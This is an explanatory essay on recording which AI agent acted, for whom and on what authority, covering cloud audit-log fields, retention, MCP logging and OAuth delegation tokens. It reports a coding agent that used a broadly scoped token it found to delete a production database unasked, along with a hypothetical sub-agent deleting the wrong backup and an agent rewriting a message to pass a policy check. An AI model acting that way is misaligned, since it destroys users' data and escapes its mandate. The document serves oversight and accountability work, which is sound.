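# Recording who did what on whose authority: audit logs, scoped tokens and AI agents

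## What a record of an agent's action must show

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and interfaces, such as reading files, sending messages, calling other programs or deleting data. Companies have long logged what people and programs do on their computers and limited what each can access. Agents make both harder because they work out for themselves how to fulfil a request, often hand part of the work to other agents, and commonly act under an account that belongs to no particular person. Holding someone accountable for the result requires a single record of which agent acted and for whom, what it did, and what authorized it to do so. Existing tools supply parts of this record, but no widely adopted standard combines them in a form that an outsider can check.

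### The wrong backup

Suppose Maria, an engineer at a small software company, asks an agent to delete last year's test backups. The agent starts a sub-agent to do the job. The sub-agent enters the company's cloud account under a role called backup-cleaner and deletes a production backup, a copy of the database that the company's customers use. Nobody notices until the company needs that backup.

Whoever has to find out what happened will probably start from one line in the cloud provider's log: backup-cleaner deleted this backup at this time. The line is correct and settles almost nothing. The investigator's questions are these:

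1. Which run of which agent made the call?
2. For whom was it acting?
3. What exactly did it do?
4. What permitted the call?
5. What had Maria asked for?
6. Can anyone trust the record that answers the other five?

A *run* is one execution of an agent from start to finish. The same agent may run fifty times in a night for different people, so the answer to the first question must identify the run as well as the agent. The *actor* is the party that made a given call (a person, a program, or one particular run of an agent). The *user*, here Maria, is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

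Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, arrive at a similar list by asking what a defensible audit finding has to contain. They write it as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ the verdict (the action complied with a stated policy or violated it), $r$ the party or chain of parties responsible, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the evidence. Take away any one of the five and the finding is either incomplete or untrustworthy. Maria's request has no slot of its own in this scheme. It counts only if somebody has turned it into a policy that a machine can check, which for a sentence typed to an agent on a busy afternoon is rarely the case, and that is the reason for giving it a separate line above.

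A log may lack the detail needed to answer even the third question, which seems the simplest of the six. Nian and colleagues describe a log that contains a call to a database but neither the query nor the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. For Maria's company, the equivalent would be a row for a deletion without the identifier of the backup. A log can also omit context. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether it went through without incident or the agent worked around a rule.

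The first two questions also split further. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, separates the party that requested an action from the agent that planned it and the agent that executed it. A summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it alone. In Maria's case, most of the blame depends on that difference, because either the first agent passed her request on badly or the sub-agent misread a clear request.

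### What the existing tools supply

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of the calls that people and programs make to a system, which its operator keeps for later inspection. NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects several official definitions, some stricter than others. Under the simplest, the record must show who accessed a system and what they did there. Under the stricter ones, it must contain enough to reconstruct the whole sequence around an event, from inception to result. The cloud log in Maria's case does not meet the stricter definitions, because the sequence began with a sentence she typed into a different system.

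Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which reproduces an item from NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. It does not require the record to show what authority the actor had or what anyone had asked for. This omission is reasonable when a person logs in and clicks "delete", because the same person decides to delete and does it. When a person asks an agent to delete something, the request and the deletion are two events in two systems.

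Identity, which is on the list, may not show which person or program acted. A *role* in a cloud system is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a while. *IAM roles*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that a role is meant for anyone who needs it rather than for one person, and that whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials. So the name backup-cleaner in the log identifies the role but not who was using it, which could be a nightly clean-up script or either of two simultaneous runs of the sub-agent.

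An *access token* is a credential, normally short-lived, that a program presents to a service in place of a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the main standard for such tokens, gives the example of a customer who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could do anything she can, and she could stop it only by changing the password. Under OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it when fetching the photos.

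A token's *scope* limits what its holder can use it for. In OAuth, the scope is a list of labels separated by spaces, and the operator of the server that issues the token defines the labels. A label could be "backups:delete", but it is hard to imagine one that means "last year's test backups, as Maria understood the phrase". Tokens can also include other information, such as the names of the user and the agent, though many include neither name.

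The remaining two concepts come from cryptography and bear on the sixth question. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data. Changing one character of a log entry changes its fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second entry with the same fingerprint. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The hash shows that an entry has not changed since someone took the fingerprint, as long as a person editing the log cannot reach the stored fingerprint. The signature shows which key was used to sign the entry, but neither a hash nor a signature shows that the entry is true.

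An *append-only log* uses these devices, usually by arranging the hashes in a tree, so that people can add entries but cannot alter or remove any without detection. Few agent systems have this kind of protection. Of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two gave their records any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Permission and mandate

The fourth and fifth questions sound alike, and a good deal of confusion about agents comes from treating them as one. *Permission* is what a system's access rules would let the actor do. *Mandate* is what the user actually asked for or approved. *Authority*, what entitles the actor to act, takes both. The role backup-cleaner had permission to delete the production backup; otherwise the cloud would have refused the call. Maria's mandate covered test backups. The sub-agent therefore acted with permission and without mandate, and every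 check that the cloud ran came out clean. (The opposite also happens, when a user asks for something that the role cannot touch. Then the call fails and nobody loses data, which is why one hears less about it.)

Something very similar happened in April 2026. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage. The source is an incident database entry whose summary was written by an AI system. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. In that account, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's deletion command. Whoever created the token had given it the widest scope available, the whole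 account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project. Railway's interface handled the call exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script. The two sources disagree on the damage. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, whereas Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of the customer's data and that the backups had only looked unavailable. Railway has an obvious interest in reporting less damage, but it is also the party with access to the disks.

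Abdelwahab writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database"; it had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. A log of authenticated calls would not show this, because it would look the same if the customer had ordered the deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap, in which a call passes every formal check but cannot be traced to a person. The paper ranks such a call as more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. That seems right for detection, since a call without credentials at least sets off an alarm.

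Logging more actions does not help if the log omits a field needed to check a rule, as a proposition by Nian and colleagues shows. Suppose the rule is that deleting a production backup requires the user's prior approval. An automated check of this rule needs certain fields, including one for the approval, and can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable from this record". The proposition states that if even one required field is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the result is "undecidable". Without the approval field, the record is the same whether or not Maria approved the deletion, so no computation on it can distinguish the two cases. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it means that a company can log every deletion it makes and still be unable to settle a dispute about one of them.

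Even with the column added, an empty approval field for the production backup could mean either that Maria never gave an approval or that she gave one and the software failed to record it. Explicit markers for the start and end of each approval step might distinguish the two cases, but Nian and colleagues consider this an open measurement problem.

### Joining the records

Most of what the investigator needs may well exist somewhere. The platform that runs the agents may have kept Maria's request, the server that issued the token may have recorded who received it, and the cloud provider has a record of the deletion. Connecting these records is a *join*, the database operation that finds rows in two tables that hold the same value in a shared column and combines each match into one row. The shared value is the *join key*.

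Suppose the token server's table shows that token t-41 was issued to run 7 of the sub-agent on behalf of Maria, and the cloud's table lists t-41 next to the deletion of the production backup. An investigator can match the two rows on t-41 and see that run 7 deleted the backup while acting for Maria. If the cloud's row has no token identifier, the investigator has only timestamps to go on and cannot tell apart two runs that used backup-cleaner in the same minute.

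An investigator matching actions to requests wants an outer join, which keeps rows that have no match and leaves the missing fields blank. An inner join would drop those rows without warning, including any deletion with no matching request, which is the kind of action the investigator is looking for.

The three tools contribute to the joined record roughly as follows, in their ordinary form and without special configuration.

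| Question | Audit trail | Scoped access token | Append-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run of which agent? | In part: the role, seldom the run | In part: the program that received the token | Blank |
| For whom? | Blank once a shared role stands in between | Answered if the issuer names the user | Blank |
| What exactly did it do? | Answered, if the row includes the details of the call | Blank: a token limits what its holder could do | Blank |
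| What permitted it? | In part: the role in use | Answered, as broadly as the scope is worded | Blank |
| What had the user asked for? | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Can the record be trusted? | As far as one trusts its operator | For the token alone, if the issuer signed it | Answered for changes made after an entry goes in |

The append-only log has many blanks because it protects what people write into it but adds no facts of its own. The fifth row is more serious because Maria's words are in the agent platform's conversation history, if the platform keeps one, and none of the three tools covers that history.

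### Who asks for such records

By their own estimate, most organisations could not produce such a record. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body for cloud security, reported that 84% of the organisations it surveyed doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. A more widely quoted figure from the same survey, 28%, has been reported in two ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives it as the share of organisations that can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. In the trade press, *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* gives it as the share that can trace agents to "an initiating system or human". That test is easier to meet, so the share that could trace an action to Maria may be lower. In a second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds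 of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly tell the activity of agents from that of people. Vendors of identity software paid for both surveys (Strata Identity for the first, Aembit for the second), and respondents assessed their own organisations. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the overall pattern is consistent with how shared roles work.

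Governments and researchers, as well as vendors, now want better records. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems will have to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The most specific account of what agents require came from the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which brought researchers, AI developers and government bodies to Singapore in May 2026. Participants set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Another principle, on traceable identity, covers which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. The participants called their findings exploratory, and the findings are not binding.

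The auditability principle is useful to someone building a record because it divides up the work. An agent's developers should build logging that captures its inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and traces of its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer, the organisation using the agent, adapts the logging to its own circumstances, protects the logs against tampering, and monitors them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them must keep the trails coherent across agents and companies.

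In the case of the deleted backup, this makes the developer responsible for recording Maria's request, because it was an input to the first agent. Her employer is responsible for protecting the log, and whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for preserving the link between the two agents. That could be the developer, the employer or a third company. The cloud provider has no duty under this principle, although it has roles under others in the set. Yet the provider wrote the only line about the deletion that the investigator had at the start, and it decides which fields that line contains.

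## What cloud audit trails record

On AWS, the investigator's first line would come from CloudTrail, the service that logs calls to a customer's cloud account. CloudTrail records each request as one *event*, a set of named fields in JSON (a text format that people and programs can both read). Google and Microsoft have equivalent services. The events usually identify the action well, but how well they identify the party behind it depends largely on choices the customer made before anything went wrong.

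### One deletion, field by field

AWS (2025) publishes a sample event for a backup deletion from 2019, in which the caller is the root user, the identity with full control of the account. With Maria's sub-agent in the root user's place and the format brought up to date, the event might look like this (with invented values and without a few minor fields):

```
{
  "eventVersion": "1.11",
  "userIdentity": {
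    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLE:cleanup",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/backup-cleaner/cleanup",
    "accountId": "123456789012",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "backup-cleaner" },
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-09-14T01:58:07Z" }
    }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T02:13:24Z",
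  "eventSource": "backup.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteRecoveryPoint",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.64",
  "userAgent": "aws-sdk-java",
  "requestParameters": {
    "backupVaultName": "Default",
    "recoveryPointArn": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1::snapshot/snap-05f4example"
  },
  "responseElements": null,
  "requestID": "f1f1b33a-example",
  "eventID": "2dd70080-example",
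  "eventType": "AwsApiCall",
  "eventCategory": "Management"
}
```

The `userIdentity` block describes the caller. The type "AssumedRole" means the caller used temporary credentials that came with a role. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists ten types for ordinary calls, including root users, named users, roles and AWS's own services, but none for AI agents. The role's name, backup-cleaner, is under `sessionIssuer`. The `creationDate` shows AWS issued the credentials a quarter of an hour before the deletion. The `accessKeyId` identifies those credentials without revealing the secret part, but AWS warns that this field can be empty.

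The last part of the `arn`, after the role, is the *session name*, here "cleanup". Whoever requests the credentials chooses it, so its value to an investigator depends on the agent platform. A fixed name such as "cleanup" adds no information beyond the role's name. The platform should instead use a name that identifies the run, such as "run-7", which takes almost no effort. Administrators can also require a specific session name in the rules on who may take on a role, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*.

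A second string, `sourceIdentity`, is missing from the event above because nobody set it. It identifies the person or program that originally took on the role. Once set, it cannot be changed during the session, and it carries over if the session is used to take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. The session name is chosen anew for each role. Suppose the platform starts the first agent's session with the source identity "maria" and the session name "run-3", and the sub-agent uses that session to take on backup-cleaner under the session name "run-7". The deletion event would then contain both "maria" and "run-7", while "run-3" would appear only in the earlier event that recorded the sub-agent taking on the role.

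A source identity can have at most 64 characters, which is enough for a name but not for a request. AWS does not control what goes into it, so a platform could write "maria" for a job that Maria never asked for, unless the company restricts the permitted values. CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a member of staff. People cannot use AWS's web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity, which may irritate engineers who share the role with the agents.

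Four other identity fields appear only in certain cases. The `onBehalfOf` field holds a user ID when the request comes from a caller that signed in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff. It is absent from requests made with plain backup-cleaner credentials, so it would not identify Maria there. The `invokedBy` field names an AWS service that made the request, and `invokedByDelegate` gives the account of an outside product provider to which the customer has delegated access. The `inScopeOf` field can name the piece of infrastructure to which AWS issued the credentials, such as a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. If the sub-agent ran as a Lambda function, the investigator would learn which function it was but not which run.

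The fields for the action are more satisfactory. `eventSource` and `eventName` show that the caller asked AWS Backup to delete a recovery point, AWS's term for a single backup, and `requestParameters` identifies the backup. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail normally drops all the parameters if they exceed 100 KB, but those for a deletion like this one are much smaller. `eventTime` is when the request finished, by the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. The event has no error code, so the deletion succeeded.

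Nothing in the parameters, including the ID "snap-05f4example", shows that this was a production backup. Companies usually distinguish production backups from test backups with tags, short labels attached to a resource, and CloudTrail can add tags to an event in a field called `eventContext`. However, AWS states that events about deleted resources will not have the resource's tags. The company therefore needs its own inventory of backups, kept somewhere the deletion would not affect.

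The `userAgent` field identifies the software that sent the request, not an AI agent. Here it names AWS's library for Java, and a clean-up script written with the same library would produce the same value. Of the two identifiers at the end, AWS Backup generates the `requestID` and CloudTrail generates the `eventID`. If a single action concerns two AWS accounts, each account receives its own event, and both events have the same `sharedEventID`. None of these identifiers contains anything from the agent platform, so the event can be linked to Maria's request only if the platform saved an AWS identifier or put one of its own into the session.

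The investigator may also find a second event for the same deletion. AWS lists "BackupDeleted" among the events that AWS Backup generates on its own. The identity block in AWS's sample of another such event, for a completed backup, contains only the account number and service name. If BackupDeleted follows the same pattern, it will not include even the role.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's counterpart is Cloud Audit Logs. According to Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, its entries list the caller under `authenticationInfo`, usually as an email address. A program normally runs under a *service account*, an identity that belongs to software instead of a person, so the entry for Maria's sub-agent would show the address of a backup-cleaner account. Such entries have the same limit as AWS entries for a shared role.

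Google's audit logs have a field, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, that lists the identities that obtained a service account's credentials in order to act through it. If the first agent has its own service account and uses it to act as backup-cleaner, the list contains the first agent's account. But if the sub-agent runs on a machine that already has backup-cleaner's credentials, there is no hand-over for Google to record.

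In a Google Cloud audit log entry, the `authorizationInfo` field lists each permission that Google checked for the call, the resource concerned, and whether the check succeeded. An entry for deleting a disk snapshot would contain the permission `compute.snapshots.delete` and a `granted` value of true. The standard CloudTrail event has no such field, so an investigator using CloudTrail has to infer from the call's success that some policy permitted it. Google's `authoritySelector` field records only the authority that the requester specified, and Google Cloud notes that the requester may not have been allowed to use it.

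Google also removes some identities from its logs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, a read-only request that fails for lack of permission may be logged without the caller's email address, unless the caller is a service account. Successful calls and all write operations keep the address, with exceptions for a few services, so the log entry for a deletion would normally include it. Firestore, one of Google's databases, logs more than usual. When a caller signs in with certain tokens from outside Google, the audit entry includes the token's contents, so anything the issuer put in the token about the user or the agent reaches the log without further work.

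In Microsoft's cloud, the Azure activity log records operations on resources, while the sign-in logs of Entra, Microsoft's directory service, record how people and programs obtained their tokens. An activity entry has a `caller`, which for a program is usually an identifier rather than a readable name, and `claims`, which are statements copied from the token the caller presented. The claims can identify both the user and the program when the program uses a token that a user delegated to it, but only the program when it signs in as itself. The entry's `authorization` block records the operation Azure checked, the part of the account it applied to and often the role that allowed it, which comes closer to explaining why the call succeeded than CloudTrail does.

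The Entra log shows when the program signed in and from where. If the token's identifier is in both logs, an investigator can match the deletion to one sign-in. Otherwise, the investigator can connect the two records only by the program's identity and the time.

The table sets out the main fields for each part of the record. Permission and mandate have separate rows.

| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud Audit Logs | Azure activity log |
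|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | `userIdentity`: role and session name | `authenticationInfo`: email address of the user or service account | `caller`, `claims` |
| Party behind the actor | `sourceIdentity` or `onBehalfOf`, if present | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, if the actor used another identity's credentials | `claims`, if the token names a user |
| Action | `eventSource`, `eventName`, `requestParameters` | `serviceName`, `methodName`, `resourceName`, `request` | `operationName`, `resourceId` |
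| Outcome | `errorCode`, `responseElements` | `status`, `response` | `status` |
| Authority: permission | The role's name, but no record of the check | `authorizationInfo`: permission and result | `authorization`: operation, scope and often the role |
| Authority: mandate | No field | No field | No field |
| Identifiers | `requestID`, `eventID` | `insertId` | `eventDataId`, `correlationId` |

### Whether there is an event at all

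All of this depends on the provider having logged the call. By default, providers log calls that administer a resource much more thoroughly than calls that use the data inside it.

AWS's terms are *management events* and *data events*. Deleting a recovery point through AWS Backup is a management event, which CloudTrail logs by default. But many small companies keep backups as ordinary files in S3, AWS's storage service, and deleting a file there is a data event. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* states that trails do not log data events by default. If Maria's company kept its backups in S3, it could lose the same database copy in the same way and have no record of the deletion in CloudTrail.

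Until June 2025, even with data events turned on, CloudTrail logged a request to S3 to delete many files at once as a single event that identified the caller and the storage area but did not list the files. AWS (2025) then announced more detailed logging of these requests, which its web console also uses as the standard way to delete files. Anyone investigating an older deletion may still find the earlier kind of event, which would not show whether the production backup was among the files.

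Google makes a similar distinction. *Admin Activity* logs cover changes to the configuration of resources, and customers cannot switch them off. *Data Access* logs cover reading configuration and reading or changing the customer's own data. Google leaves these off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data warehouse, because they can become very large. The remaining logs cover automatic changes by Google's own systems and calls that a security policy blocked. Azure keeps its activity log automatically, but customers have to choose a destination for most logs of what happens inside a resource.

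Cost explains some of these defaults, but it is a poor reason for a small company to keep them. AWS doesn't charge to deliver the first copy of management events to the customer's storage, and it charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. Ten million data events a month would therefore cost $10, plus storage. A company whose applications read millions of files an hour would pay much more, but it can limit logging to particular operations. Logging only deletions would cover the case that matters here.

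Retention also limits what an investigator can find. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes an event history that every customer gets automatically, which holds 90 days of management events separately for each AWS geographic region. Keeping events longer requires a *trail*, which copies them to storage where the customer can keep them indefinitely. If Maria's company took four months to notice the deletion and nobody had set up a trail, the record of it would be gone. AWS describes the event history as immutable, and trails can add integrity files for detecting later changes, but neither can recover an event that has expired.

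Google keeps Admin Activity logs for 400 days and, by default, Data Access logs for 30. Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days, but Entra's sign-in logs last 30 days on paid licences and seven on the free one. An Azure customer who investigates a deletion two months later can still find the deletion in the activity log, but not the sign-in that would help explain it, unless the customer exported the sign-in logs before they expired.

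Events also arrive late. CloudTrail delivers them about five minutes after a call on average, and AWS does not guarantee that time. The coding agent in the PocketOS incident needed nine seconds for its deletion, so an alert based on such a log would have come after the data was gone. The events in the log files are in no particular order, so a program that reads them must sort them. When an event is very late, or when AWS corrects one, CloudTrail adds an `addendum` field with the reason, which can be a delivery delay, missing or incorrect data, or an outage. A corrected event also refers back to the original. Somebody who exported the log a few minutes after the deletion should therefore export it again before treating it as complete.

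Failed attempts can be harder to find than successful ones. If a program in one AWS account tries to take on a role in another account and AWS refuses, the refusal does not appear in the second account's log, according to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*. If an agent tried three companies' roles before finding one that worked, the log of the account where it did damage would show only the successful attempt.

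### What the event leaves out

An audit event can arrive on time with every field filled in and still lack most of what entitled the actor to act. The first omission is the policy. CloudTrail records the role but not the rules that let the role delete backups. Google's `granted: true` confirms that the caller held the permission but doesn't show who gave it or when. An investigator can often recover the policy, because changes to it are also management events, but the relevant change is likely to be old. A company may have written the rules for backup-cleaner two years before the agent used them, far outside the 90-day history, and may have edited them since. Investigators often use today's policy to explain last month's deletion, which sometimes gives the wrong answer.

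CloudTrail's `eventContext` field can record part of the basis for authorizing a call. Besides tags, it can hold the conditions that AWS evaluated, with details of the caller, the session and the network. The field appears only in the event stores of CloudTrail Lake, AWS's paid product for searching events, and only if the customer asked for it. Ordinary trails and the event history do not include it. AWS closed Lake to new customers on May 31, 2026, and recommends its monitoring service CloudWatch for similar capabilities, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. A company building its record now therefore cannot plan on getting the field from Lake unless it was already a customer.

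The second omission is Maria's request, which no setting can capture because it never reached the cloud provider. Security teams already work around this by asking someone. Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, publishes a detection rule called *AWS Backup Recovery Point Deleted* that raises an alert when a backup is deleted. Elastic advises the analyst to confirm that the deletion was expected, and suggests excluding known administration roles once the analyst has checked them. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it would probably have silenced the alert in Maria's case, because a role whose job is deleting backups is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

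Third, the log doesn't identify the agent when several programs share a role. Teleport, which sells access-control software, gives an example from AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. It says the AgentCore gateway checks that a tool call has the correct structure but does not by default pass the caller's identity to the tool. The tool then calls AWS under its own role, so the log shows something like "lambda-service-role called ListBuckets" for every user. Teleport sells a remedy, so its claims about how common the problem is deserve some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. The same mechanism makes the log show backup-cleaner instead of Maria.

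### Separate logs for agents

Providers have begun to log agents' activity separately, and some of the new logs contain information missing from the main trail. Several concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. AWS and Google both run MCP servers for their own cloud services, so an agent can send its request to the server, which then makes the cloud call.

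A call to a tool on the AWS MCP Server can produce its own CloudTrail event. AWS's published sample contains the exact parameters the agent sent, the result it got back, and an identifier for the MCP session. Unlike the deletion event, this event shows what the agent asked the tool to do, but it still doesn't include Maria's instructions to the agent.

The documentation doesn't make clear whether a customer would have this event. The sample is marked as a data event, which trails leave out by default, but according to the same documentation, customers without a trail can look in the event history, which holds only management events. Anyone who intends to rely on these events can make a test call to see where it is recorded. Tool names can also differ slightly between CloudTrail and the agent's own log, because CloudTrail drops the prefix that the agent's software displays, so searching CloudTrail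 for the full name from the agent's log would find nothing.

Calls are easier to trace back to Maria if she signs in to the server through OAuth. CloudTrail then records her approval of the agent's software and each token that AWS issues or renews, along with an identifier for the sign-in session. Later calls made with those tokens carry the same identifier, so an investigator can trace a call to a sign-in and then to a person. However, two runs that Maria starts from a single sign-in would presumably share the identifier.

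AWS also adds two markers, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, to every call that its MCP servers make to other services. Companies can use them to write access rules that treat agents differently from people, such as a rule that refuses all deletions arriving through an MCP server. *CloudTrail*, an AWS workshop exercise, has participants search CloudTrail events for the second marker to separate agents' calls from human ones. The marker shows that a call came through an AWS-managed server but does not identify the agent. A call without the marker may still have come from an agent that used an ordinary programming library, as Maria's sub-agent did in the event above.

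Google's MCP servers write to Google's existing audit logs, under each service's name followed by "/mcp". These entries are Data Access logs, which customers have to turn on. Each entry has the usual Google fields, including the caller. If the caller is a shared service account, it is hard to tell who used it.

A *model invocation log* records what went into a language model and what came out. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, offers one that customers must switch on. It can store the full prompt and response, along with the model's name, the caller's identity and a request identifier. If both of Maria's agents ran on Bedrock, an investigator could use this log to settle the question of blame, because it would contain evidence that no other AWS log covers in full. The first agent's prompt would contain her sentence, the sub-agent's prompt would contain the instruction the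 first agent passed on, and the response just before the deletion would contain the tool call the model proposed.

The invocation log and the record of the deletion don't share a request identifier. The one in the invocation log belongs to the call to the model, and it also appears in CloudTrail's event for that call. The deletion was a separate request to a different service, so it has its own identifier. The two records may share the role, if the agent used the same one for both calls, and the backup's identifier, if it appears in the model's proposed tool call. The backup's identifier is the stronger link, since it will appear in few runs. It still shows only that the model proposed the deletion, and the software around the model could have changed or repeated the call before sending it.

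Each entry in Microsoft's audit records for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, lists the user, the time, the application in which the exchange took place, and references to the files Copilot drew on. It identifies the messages but does not contain their text, which Microsoft stores separately. Copilot normally works under the signed-in user's account, so an investigator would be able to see from the entry whom it was acting for. To learn what the user asked for, the investigator also needs access to the stored conversation, which may have been deleted under the company's rules for messages.

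*Agent telemetry* comes from the agent's own software instead of the services it calls. It usually follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each step of a job as a timed span and gives all spans from the same job a shared trace identifier. Google Cloud offers OpenTelemetry tracing alongside its audit logs for agents that use its MCP servers. In Maria's case, a trace could show the order and duration of steps as the first agent started the sub-agent and the sub-agent called the deletion tool. No cloud audit event shows this sequence. But CloudTrail's event format has no field for a trace identifier. To link a trace to a CloudTrail event, the platform would have to be set up before the deletion to put the identifier in the session name or save the `requestID` that AWS returns with each response.

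## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A cloud provider can log only the identity that a caller presents. If the sub-agent presents only backup-cleaner's credentials, no logging option will add Maria's name to the deletion event. Whoever chooses the agent's credential during setup therefore determines much of what the log can show.

### Four kinds of credential

The quickest method is to give the agent Maria's own token or password, but the log then wrongly attributes the deletion to Maria. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case from Indicio, which sells digital credentials. A traveller gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account, and one night it redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. The airline knows only that somebody redeemed the miles.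 According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST listed people oversharing credentials with their agents among the problems it was seeing in practice in August 2026.

A shared service account, such as backup-cleaner, produces a log that is accurate but uninformative. Using Maria's token at least leads the investigator to someone who knows about the request, but the wrong name in a log can end an investigation early, and Maria would have to prove that she did not do what the log shows.

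The agent can also have its own identity. That identity is all the log needs for a nightly clean-up that nobody in particular requested, but it is not enough when the agent works for several people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells an example from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, about a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. A shop that has dealt only with Ezra cannot prove which client authorized a disputed purchase. A bank that notices one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three clients.

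The best credential for attribution names both the user and the agent. This is called *delegation*. The agent acts for Maria under its own name, so both stay visible. Under *impersonation*, the agent acts with Maria's identity and only she is visible. Few services can yet rely on delegation. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November 2026 a World Bank specialist rated how well existing government infrastructure could check an agent. The specialist gave a "strong" rating for authenticating the person who approves an action, but only a "partial" rating for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts.

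### How OAuth issues a token

Delegation tokens build on the ordinary OAuth 2.0 process. If Maria's agent platform used it to reach a backup service, the steps would be these:

1. The platform's developer registers the platform with the *authorization server*, which issues the tokens, and receives an identifier called a `client_id`. In OAuth's terms, the platform is now a *client*.
2. The platform sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with the `client_id` and the scopes it wants.
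3. Maria logs in, sees which application is asking and for what, and approves.
4. The server sends her browser back to the platform with a one-time code.
5. The platform sends the code directly to the server, proves that it is the application that started the process, and receives an access token.
6. The platform presents the token with each call to the backup service, which checks it before acting.

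The `client_id` exists because of the second step. *Pushed Client Registration* (Richer and Parecki, 2025) explains that the process starts in the browser, where the server cannot yet authenticate the client. The client therefore identifies itself first and supplies the proof later.

Maria has approved an application, the platform, and the resulting token can identify them both. But basic OAuth has no place in the token to record a particular agent or run. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, concludes that unmodified OAuth leaves agents either replaying the user's token or using broad, long-lived keys. That is slightly harsh, since a token with a `client_id` at least shows that the platform was involved. Such a token can still be ambiguous, however. *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* shows one with a `client_id` and a numeric subject identifier,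 and the service cannot tell whether the number belongs to a user, an agent or one running copy of the client.

### Exchanging Maria's token for a delegation token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way for a client to trade one token for another. The client sends the authorization server a request whose main parts are:

- a *subject token*, which represents the person on whose behalf the client is asking (Maria);
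- an *actor token*, which represents the party that will use the new token (run 7 of the sub-agent);
- the service where the client intends to use the new token;
- the scope it wants.

The server checks both tokens and applies its own rules on who may act for whom. Maria's token can contain a `may_act` entry listing a party that is allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the actor token. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, often as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of JSON. Each entry in a JWT is a *claim*. Leaving aside for now the first agent, which started the sub-agent, the decoded token might look like this:

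```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://backups.example.com",
  "exp": 1789352880,
  "jti": "t-41",
  "client_id": "agent-platform",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent/run-7" },
  "scope": "backups:delete"
}
```

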